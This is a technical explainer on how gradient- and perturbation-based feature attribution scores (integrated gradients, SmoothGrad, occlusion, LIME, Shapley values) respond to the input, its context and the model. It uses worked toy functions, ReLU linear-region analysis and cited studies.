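# Whether gradient and perturbation attribution scores respond to the input, its context and the model

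## Attribution scores and what it means for them to respond

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining one output of a machine-learning model. Each technique divides a single input into parts, such as pixels or words, and gives each part an attribution score, a number for its influence on the output. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture or text. People use them to check whether a model reached its answer for an acceptable reason, so it matters what the scores depend on.

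*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) scores the pixels in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf for their influence on an image classifier's output. Pixels on the leaf stood out along with those on the insect. The classifier may well have learned that butterflies sit on leaves, which would justify the leaf's scores, but the scores could also be an artefact of the method, and the heatmap would look the same in both cases.

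Attribution works similarly for text. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and scored each detail for its influence on the hobbies that might follow. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. "Lawyer" scored 0.76, −0.20 and 0.03 for the same hobbies. Captum, the software library they used, computes these scores from the log probability of a chosen continuation, so 1.08 means that the town made golf roughly three times as likely.

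The target is the output being explained, such as the log probability of "golf" in the sentence or the classifier's score for one class in the photograph. The context of a scored part is the rest of the input. The baseline is the reference input that stands for absence. It is needed because "Palm Coast raised the odds of golf" is incomplete without a comparison. Captum's example code replaces Palm Coast with Seattle and the lawyer with a doctor. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network).

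The user chooses all of these, and the choices affect the scores. Miglani and colleagues treat "Palm Coast" as one part because replacing "Palm" alone would produce a Florida city that does not exist. The choice of target matters too. A classifier's probability for "butterfly" can rise when the evidence for butterfly grows or when the evidence for another class shrinks. The raw class score, which the classifier has not yet converted to a probability, reflects only the evidence for butterfly.

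### Seven ways to compute a score

The target is a function $f(x)$ of the input $x$, which has $d$ parts. The value of part $i$ is $x_i$, and the baseline is $x'$.

The input gradient is the derivative of the target with respect to each input value, at the given input:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated gradient scores with the linear case. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the derivative gives the weights. They took the absolute value of each weight (for colour images, the largest across the three channels) and called the result a saliency map. A high value marks a pixel where a small change moves the class score a lot. They credited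 Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique. A language model needs an extra step because its output can't be differentiated with respect to a word. Captum differentiates with respect to the word's embedding and combines the results into one score per word.

Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the value that is actually present:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

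Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score measures. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The gradient ranks B far above A, which is the right ranking for deciding where to invest the next dollar. But if somebody put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, $105,000 of the final sum comes from A and $10,000 from B, and gradient × input gives those figures. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, and argue that an explanation usually calls for the global kind.

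Both scores rely on the slope at a single point, and networks flatten out. Once the evidence for a butterfly is overwhelming, one more wing pixel changes nothing, so the slope can be near zero for the very pixels that produced the answer. This is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with it, by averaging the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

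$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the baseline's output $f(x')$ is near zero, the scores can be read as shares of the output $f(x)$. Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a single prediction and $d$ unknown scores allow infinitely many solutions.

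Raw gradient maps also tend to look speckled. To reduce the speckle, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) averages the gradients from $n$ copies of the picture, each with random noise added.

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. The averaging has a price, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as a slight loss of locality. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are more exact about it. In expectation the average equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model, one whose output at each point is the mean over the noisy neighbourhood. So SmoothGrad describes a slightly different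 function from the one that made the prediction. (The identity fails for a common variant that averages absolute values.)

Occlusion does without derivatives. It replaces one part by its baseline, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to find out which ones the classifier's output depended on. The resulting score is easy to interpret because it is the difference between two real outputs, but it depends on the size of the covered portion. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over a photograph, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

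LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes parts in random combinations and fits a simple model to the outputs. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros saying which parts stay, and $x_z$ the input with the other parts replaced. The scores are the coefficients $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

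where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original and $\Omega$ penalises explanations that use many parts.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the input. Start from the baseline, add the parts one by one in some order, note how much the target moves when part $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

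$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

Here $x_S$ is the input with the parts outside $S$ set to baseline, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) grouped several attribution methods into one class and proved that the Shapley value is the only solution in that class with a certain set of desirable properties. They named the framework SHAP. The Palm Coast scores are Shapley estimates.

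The methods differ enormously in how much compute they need. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass computes all the derivatives in one sweep from output to input.

| Method | Model runs for one input with $d$ parts | Choices besides target and parts |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | none |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | none (zero serves as baseline) |
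| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | baseline |
| SmoothGrad | $n$ gradient computations | noise level, $n$ |
| Occlusion | $d + 1$ forward | baseline |
| LIME | 1 forward per perturbed copy | replacement, weighting, penalty, number of copies |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^d$ forward | baseline |
| Shapley values, sampled | about $d$ forward per sampled order | baseline, number of orders |

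For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the model, and computing the exact Shapley values is infeasible. The Palm Coast prompt, divided into name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, needs only 32 runs for the exact values. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, while the perturbation methods (occlusion, LIME and Shapley values in their general form) need only its outputs.

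### Response to the part, to its context and to the model

Sarpong and Commey treat an attribution method as a function of a model and an input. If one divides the input into the scored part and its context, written $x_{-i}$, the score of part $i$ has three arguments:

$$\phi_i(f,\; x_i,\; x_{-i})$$

and one can ask about each separately.

The first change is to the part's own value. If the score for golf stays at 1.08 when Anchorage or any other town replaces Palm Coast, it carries no information about the town. The second change keeps Palm Coast but makes the lawyer a golf instructor. The occupation alone may make golf nearly certain, in which case the town adds little and its score should fall, even though the town is the same. The third change keeps the original sentence but replaces the language model with one that learned no link between Florida and golf. The town's score should then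 drop to about zero.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. On a linear model, gradient × input is proportional to the part's own value and does not change with the context, which is correct for that model. An edge detector would produce a different and fairly convincing heatmap for every photograph, and each pixel's value would depend on its neighbours, but the calculation would not involve a classifier. Weight randomisation tests, which replace a trained model's weights with random ones, are designed to detect that kind of failure.

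Responding to the model can mean responding to its weights or to its behaviour. A large network often has more degrees of freedom than its task requires, so two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues require the scores to be identical in that case, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients meet it because they depend only on the function, not on how the network implements it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that also meet it.

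The condition covers only networks that agree on every possible input. Two classifiers could agree on all natural photographs and differ on half-darkened ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses the model's gradients on half-darkened pictures, and computing Shapley values involves running the model on mixtures of picture and baseline, so either method could score the two classifiers differently on a photograph where they behave alike. This is probably a fault for somebody who cares only about real photographs, but not for somebody who counts behaviour on these altered inputs as part of what the model does.

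### Why more response is not always better

An attribution score should change when the model's use of the part changes, meaning the way the target depends on that part in that context and against that baseline. A change for any other reason is noise. Responding to every change of part, context and model is therefore not enough, because a random number generator would do that too.

Two of the conditions that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attribution scores concern when a part of the input should score zero. If the input and the baseline differ in only one part and produce different outputs, that part must have a nonzero score. The input gradient breaks this rule under saturation. The other condition is that any part the function does not depend on must score zero, however striking it looks to a person.

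The same holds for context. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to judge film reviews and compared five attribution methods on it, including occlusion and integrated gradients. All five agreed, and sums of scores matched the effect of removing words almost perfectly. They take this to mean that the network had become nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of its neighbours. A score that changed with the surrounding words would have been wrong for that network. Scores that ignore context therefore count against a method only if the model uses context, which needs separate evidence.

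Attribution scores can be noisy for several reasons. LIME draws its perturbed copies at random, so a second run on the same model and input can return different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in the fitting process. Removing part of the input is another source of noise. Wang and colleagues note that removal both loses information and damages the input, and that it is hard to tell which made the output fall. SmoothGrad reduces one kind of noise but may also smooth away real differences between an input and its near neighbours.

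It is often hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or an artefact of unnatural inputs, so they turned to formal conditions. These conditions are useful, but they constrain the attribution formula and don't show whether the leaf mattered to the classifier.

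### How researchers regard the methods now

Most of the methods date from 2013 to 2017, and their early evaluations were practical. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that non-experts could use LIME explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. This is good evidence that the explanations help people make a coarse choice, but weak evidence that any individual score was right.

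Later work has been more cautious. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that much of this disagreement comes from different baselines and ways of removing parts, and therefore reveals little about the model. They also ask authors to report those choices next to the heatmap. This seems right, and it means that disagreement alone does not show that any one method is wrong.

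Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey interpretability for AI safety and place attribution among the less resource-intensive methods. They find it useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on its own to explain a model's internal computation. Their main reason is that even an accurate score identifies only which inputs mattered, not what the network did with them. They also question the reliability of attribution, citing work in which some methods were insensitive to the model's parameters and others gave different scores after input transformations that do not affect the model. The survey adds no new measurements, and because these findings concern only some methods, they do not establish how any particular method behaves. Barez and colleagues also see a use for attribution in more demanding work, where researchers can apply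 the same calculations to a network's internal activations and check a high score by removing the part it was assigned to and measuring the effect.

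## How each score varies with the input and its surroundings

A score can respond only to what its formula contains, so the formulas alone partly show how each score varies. The table shows the main differences using three functions of two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The baseline is zero for all three, and each pair gives the score of $x_1$ followed by the score of $x_2$.

| Function and input | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
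|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ at (100, 1) | 115 | (1.05, 10) | (105, 10) | (105, 10) | (105, 10) | (105, 10) |
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | 6 | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 5) | 10 | (5, 2) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| $\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$ at (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weighted sum is the investment example again, in thousands of dollars. Its gradient is (1.05, 10) at every input, so it carries no information about the amounts invested. The other scores do reflect those amounts. If the first investment doubles to 200, its score doubles to 210. If the second grows from 1 to 50, the first investment's score stays at 105, which is correct because the return on one does not depend on the other.

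In the product, neither part affects the output while the other is zero. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 5 while $x_1$ stays at 2 raises every score of $x_1$ but leaves the gradient of $x_2$ at 2. With $x_2 = 3$, occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of $f(2,3) - f(0,3) = 6$ and also gives $x_2$ a score of 6, so the two scores sum to twice the output. For integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input is $3\alpha$. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying by $x_1 = 2$ gives 3. The Shapley value is also 3, the average of the 0 gained by adding $x_1$ first and the 6 gained by adding it second.

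The last function adds the two parts and caps the sum at 1. At (1, 1), either part alone would be enough to reach the cap. The slope is zero and removing one part leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and occlusion both give each part zero. Integrated gradients gives each part 0.5 because the straight line from (0, 0) reaches the cap halfway, and the derivative is 1 before that point and 0 after it. The Shapley value is also 0.5 for each part, the average of its contributions when added first (1) and second (0). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to show that perturbation methods can fail where gradients do.

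This is saturation, which has two causes, and occlusion works for only one of them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, where a single part has passed the point beyond which it no longer raises the output. The gradient is 0, but occlusion gives 1 because removing the part lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the two-part function, the neighbour alone keeps the output at its maximum, so occlusion also gives 0.

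Whether a zero is a mistake depends on what the score is for. A zero for $x_1$ correctly predicts that removing $x_1$ alone won't change the output. But it is a poor explanation of what produced the output, because two zeros attribute none of the output of 1 to either input.

### Mixed derivatives as the measure of context dependence

To find out how a score responds to a neighbour, one can differentiate the score with respect to that neighbour. For the gradient this gives the mixed second derivative:

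$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right) = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

It is 0 for the weighted sum and 1 for the product, where the gradient of $x_1$ accordingly rises by 2 when $x_2$ rises by 2. Occlusion compares whole steps instead of slopes, so its response is a finite difference. If $x_j$ moves from $a$ to $b$ and everything else stays put, the occlusion score of part $i$ changes by

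$$\big[f(x_i,b)-f(0,b)\big]-\big[f(x_i,a)-f(0,a)\big]=\int_a^b\!\!\int_0^{x_i}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(s,t)\,ds\,dt$$

For the product this is $10 - 6 = 4$, which equals the area of the rectangle (2 by 2) times the mixed derivative of 1. The other scores also depend on the mixed derivative. Gradient × input multiplies it by $x_i$, and integrated gradients averages it along the straight line, with more weight near the input. With two parts, the Shapley value changes by half as much as occlusion.

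All these responses are zero if the model is additive, meaning $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. An additive model need not be linear. In $x_1^2 + x_2$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1$, which varies with the value of $x_1$ but not with its context. The mixed derivative therefore provides separate evidence of whether the model uses context at all, which an attribution score cannot provide.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, turned this into a method. An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they applied integrated gradients to it a second time, to measure how much part $j$ contributed to the score of part $i$. They call the result Integrated Hessians (the Hessian is the table of second derivatives). For two different parts and a zero baseline it is

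$$\Gamma_{ij} = x_i\,x_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f(\alpha\beta x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Their clearest example is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients gives the switches the same scores whether both are on or both are off. The interaction value is negative when both are on and zero when both are off, so it distinguishes switches that cancel each other from switches that do nothing. Plain occlusion also distinguishes them, because when both are on, turning either one off raises the output to 1, so each scores −1.

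Janizek and colleagues also compared two film-review classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, predicted a positive review with 98.2 per cent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network trained from scratch predicted a negative review with 97.6 per cent confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". So a score for "bad" ought to depend heavily on "not" in the transformer and much less in the convolutional network. This sentence is only an illustration, but they also tested the method on simulated data, where its results matched the known interactions more closely than those of the methods they compared it with.

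A part's main effect is defined as what is left of its score after subtracting its interactions. The term can be misleading. In the product at (2, 3), $\Gamma_{12}$ is 1.5, which leaves $x_1$ a main effect of 1.5, even though $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is absent.

### Occlusion and integrated gradients as averages along different paths

Occlusion looks like a different kind of calculation from a gradient, but Ancona and colleagues show that it is also an average of gradients. A difference between two outputs equals the integral of the slope between them, so

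$$f(x)-f(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_1,\dots,\alpha x_i,\dots,x_d)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients has the same form, except that the derivative inside the integral is taken at $\alpha x$, so all the parts grow together. Occlusion keeps the context at its full value while the scored part grows from zero. In the product at (2, 3), the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3 everywhere on occlusion's path and averages 1.5 on the straight line. Multiplying by $x_1 = 2$ gives a score of 6 for occlusion and 3 for integrated gradients. With the ceiling at (1, 1), occlusion's path runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1), where the output is already at its maximum, so the derivative and the score are both zero.

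Integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in output because they come from the slopes along a single path shared by all parts. Occlusion scores may not, because occlusion uses a separate path for each part, each ending at the full input, and so can count a joint effect twice or not at all.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe the Shapley value as an average over $d!$ paths, one for each order in which the $d$ parts of the input can be switched from baseline to actual value. Each path follows the edges of a box, switching one part at a time. Occlusion is a part's contribution when it is always switched last. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some corners of the box could distort the scores, because they combine input and baseline in ways that may be unlike anything in the training data.

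Gradient × input uses only the slope at the end of the path. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the change in output if the input is set to zero. When one part is removed, the estimate is exact if the function is linear in that part with the context held fixed, so gradient × input and occlusion agree on the product. They differ when the slope varies with the part's own value. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), the output is 12 and removing $x_1$ reduces it to 0, but gradient × input gives $x_1$ a score of 24. Adding a second-derivative term corrects the estimate to 12, and this correction also matters for gradient estimates inside language models.

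Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on every row of the table, but only because the functions are simple. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows how each method divides a joint effect. The paper expands the function around the baseline as a sum of products of the parts. A term with one part is that part's independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to every part involved, the Shapley value divides it equally, and integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), the scores are (12, 12) for occlusion, (6, 6) for Shapley and (8, 4) for integrated gradients.

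Deng and colleagues give the example of a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 for a book, plus 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present. With all three in the picture, occlusion gives the book 5 and the Shapley value gives it 3⅔. Without the lamp, both give it 3. The book's score falls because its surroundings changed, by 2 under occlusion and by ⅔ under the Shapley value. Deng and colleagues also classify gradient × input as a method that includes only independent effects in its scores. This is true of the linear model they substitute for the network at $x$, but not of the function itself. In the product, neither part has an independent effect, yet gradient × input gives each a score of 6.

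Integrated gradients scores can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$, the smaller part, while Shapley assigns half to each, and they consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective. If $x_2$ is lowered, the integrated gradients score of $x_1$ stays the same until $x_2$ falls below 1, when $x_2$ becomes the smaller part and gets the entire output. The scores are (1, 0) at (1, 1.1) and (0, 0.9) at (1, 0.9), although the output changes by only 0.1. The Shapley scores change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.45). So averaging along a path does not guarantee that a score changes smoothly with its context, and two very different heatmaps for nearly identical inputs are not enough to conclude that the model treated the inputs differently.

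### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues call occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input global attribution methods because they measure the presence of a part of the input against a baseline. They call the plain gradient local because it describes only infinitesimally small changes around the input. Local scores are suited to constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs minimally altered to make a model fail. Elsewhere in the field, "local" usually means that an explanation concerns a single prediction, and all of these methods are local in that sense.

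Local and global attribution scores respond to the input differently. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argue in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, for piecewise linear functions, no set of scores can satisfy both a local and a global condition. The local condition, which they call weak dependence, requires the scores to stay the same as long as the input stays within one linear piece. The global condition, a loose form of completeness, requires that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. On a single piece the function is $w \cdot x + b$, which has $d+1$ parameters, but there are only $d$ scores, too few to encode them all.

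Srinivas and Fleuret's example function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) the gradient is (3, 1), so a small change in $x_1$ affects the output more than the same change in $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6) respectively. It ranks $x_2$ higher at the first input and $x_1$ higher at the last, even though the same formula applies to both, which Srinivas and Fleuret find counter-intuitive.

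Integrated gradients measures contributions from a baseline of zero. The first unit of $x_2$ contributed 3 and the first unit of $x_1$ only 1, and that early advantage still dominates at 1.5 but not at 4. The score correctly describes how the output built up from zero, but it would mislead someone who used this global score for the local purpose of deciding whether to increase $x_1$ or $x_2$ next.

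Their remedy is to score the network's constants as well. A neuron adds a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. In the kind of network they study, the gradient × input scores and the bias scores add up exactly to the output. One network that computes the function with the ceiling is $1 - \max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$, and at (1, 1) its whole output is attributed to the leading constant 1. This accounts for the missing output, but a user who wanted to know about the two parts learns only that a small change to either one would not change the output.

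### Networks of rectified linear units

The most common building block in image classifiers of the 2010s was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a neuron that outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. It is either off, with output zero, or on, with output $z$. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, explain that once the on-off pattern of the units is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, so its gradient is constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, a polyhedron, and crossing one of its flat faces switches a unit. Almost every input lies strictly inside a region because the shared faces have a lower dimension than the regions, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes.

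The gradient is constant inside each region, so a change of context can alter the parts' gradients only if it moves the input across a border, and it can then alter all of them at once. The function with the ceiling has two regions, one on each side of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The next table shows the scores of $x_1$ as $x_2$ grows, with $x_1$ fixed at 0.8.

| $x_2$ | Gradient | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
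|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The gradient drops from 1 to 0 as $x_2$ passes 0.2. The occlusion score declines steadily from that point, because it compares two inputs that can lie in different regions. Such jumps can also inflate a score. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit with a bias of −10. When its input rises from just below 10 to just above, the output is still almost zero, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give scores equal to the near-zero output.

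Lee and colleagues calculate how far an input can move before its gradient changes. They show that this distance, to the nearest border, is the smallest value of $|z_j| / \lVert\nabla z_j\rVert$ over all units $j$, where $\nabla z_j$ is the derivative of $z_j$ with respect to the input. At (0.8, 0.1) in the example it is $0.1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.07. They consider the unstable derivatives of ordinary deep networks a problem for explanation, and propose a training method to widen the regions around the data. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ordinary training tended to move borders away from the training points, but that spheres around those points still tended to contain more regions than spheres elsewhere.

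Real networks have many regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised an algorithm that finds every region border on a straight line between two inputs. They ran it on lines from a black image to test images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and found on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces for three networks of increasing size. The input gradient at a test image describes only the last piece of its line, which contains that image.

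*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) relays an argument that the number of regions may overstate how nonlinear a network effectively is, since neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements are mixed. Between an image and an adversarial copy of it, the gradient differed from its value at the image by more than 250 per cent on average, so the slopes along that line were not similar. On the line from black, however, about 90 well-placed samples of the gradient brought integrated gradients within 5 per cent of the exact scores for the two smaller networks (some outliers aside), so most of the thousands of borders evidently make little difference to the average.

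Scores computed from too few samples can be badly wrong. The usual advice is to add samples until the scores sum to nearly $f(x) - f(x')$, but a correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are correct. When Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped adding samples at that point, the mean relative error of the scores was 24 to 45 per cent, depending on the network.

ReLU networks also complicate the use of mixed derivatives. The second derivative of a linear piece is zero, so computing it at an input reveals no interaction, however strong. The interaction occurs entirely at the borders between pieces, where the derivative does not exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. In the example, the gradient of $x_1$ then falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead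 of jumping. A larger $\beta$ makes the fall steeper and narrower, but the total change is always −1, and the finite difference that governs occlusion captures it with or without smoothing. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that integrated gradients scores on ReLU networks coincide with those on softplus approximations, so the replacement is harmless for that method.

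Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have attention layers that multiply activations by one another. This means they are not piecewise linear, and the gradient for one word can shift with any change to another word. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient changes only when the input crosses a border between linear regions.

### The size of the occluded patch

Occluding one pixel at a time often shows very little. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable if any one pixel is missing but not if a wheel is. The ceiling function behaves the same way with more parts. Suppose a wheel occupies six pixels, each with the value 1, and a detector outputs their sum up to a maximum of 3. Covering up to three pixels changes nothing, while covering four lowers the output by 1, five by 2 and all six by 3. With patches of three pixels or fewer,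 the heatmap would be blank, and a reader might conclude that the wheel is irrelevant.

For two parts, the effect of covering both follows from the single scores and one correction:

$$f(x_1,x_2)-f(0,0) = \text{occ}_1+\text{occ}_2-\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,0)-f(0,x_2)+f(0,0)\big]$$

where $\text{occ}_i$ is the occlusion score of part $i$. The bracket is the finite difference that measured occlusion's response to context, with the neighbour now moving all the way from baseline to its actual value. For parts that need each other it is positive: in the product at (2, 3) it is 6, and covering both parts costs 6, not 12. For parts that can replace each other it is negative. At (1, 1) under the ceiling it is −1, so covering both costs 1 even though each scored 0. In an additive model it is zero, and the size of the patch affects only the resolution of the map.

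This explains why, when Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on its subject only when the squares were larger. They also compared one-pixel occlusion with integrated gradients on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. To test the two methods, they removed pixels in order of score. At first, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output more, but after about 20 removals integrated gradients had the better ranking. They conclude that occlusion measures each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients is better at capturing pixels that affect the output together.

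A single digit would not establish that, so they repeated the comparison with random sets of parts on several image and text tasks. For each input they drew 100 sets of a given size and checked how well the sum of the scores matched the effect of removing the whole set. Scores from occluding one part at a time match that effect exactly for sets of one. In every experiment, their correlation with the measured effect fell steadily as the sets grew, though on simple models it remained rather high for medium-sized sets.

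Larger patches introduce a different error. All the pixels under a patch receive the same score, so a piece of sky that shares a square with part of the wheel gets the wheel's score. Deng and colleagues prove that, in general, a pixel's patch score includes every interaction that involves any pixel in the patch, even those that don't involve the pixel itself. A user can tell the two errors apart by comparing several patch sizes. An effect that appears only under large patches suggests that pixels can stand in for one another, while one that shrinks to a corner as the patches get smaller suggests that the rest of the square was not involved.

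## Where gradient and perturbation scores coincide, and what neither guarantees

Some gradient and perturbation methods agree by construction, so matching heatmaps from two such methods are not independent confirmation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME have the same expected scores, whatever the model has learned.

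Their version, continuous LIME or C-LIME, adds random noise to the input values instead of switching parts off. Both methods draw noisy copies $a$ of the input $x$ from the same normal distribution, with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. (If every part gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$.) SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the copies. C-LIME fits a linear function $w\cdot a+b$ to the model's outputs by least squares, and the weights $w$ are the scores. With unlimited copies,

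$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] \;=\; w \;=\; \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$ lists the covariance of the output with each part's noisy value.

For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions. With a single part, the density $p$ of the noisy copies satisfies $p'(a)=-\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$, so integration by parts moves the derivative from the model to the density:

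$$\int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da=-\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a-x)\,f(a)\,p(a)\,da=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

The outputs alone therefore determine the average slope. C-LIME minimises $\mathbb{E}[(f(a)-w\cdot a-b)^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=\mathbb{E}[f(a)]-w\cdot x$. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\Sigma w=\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$, the same answer.

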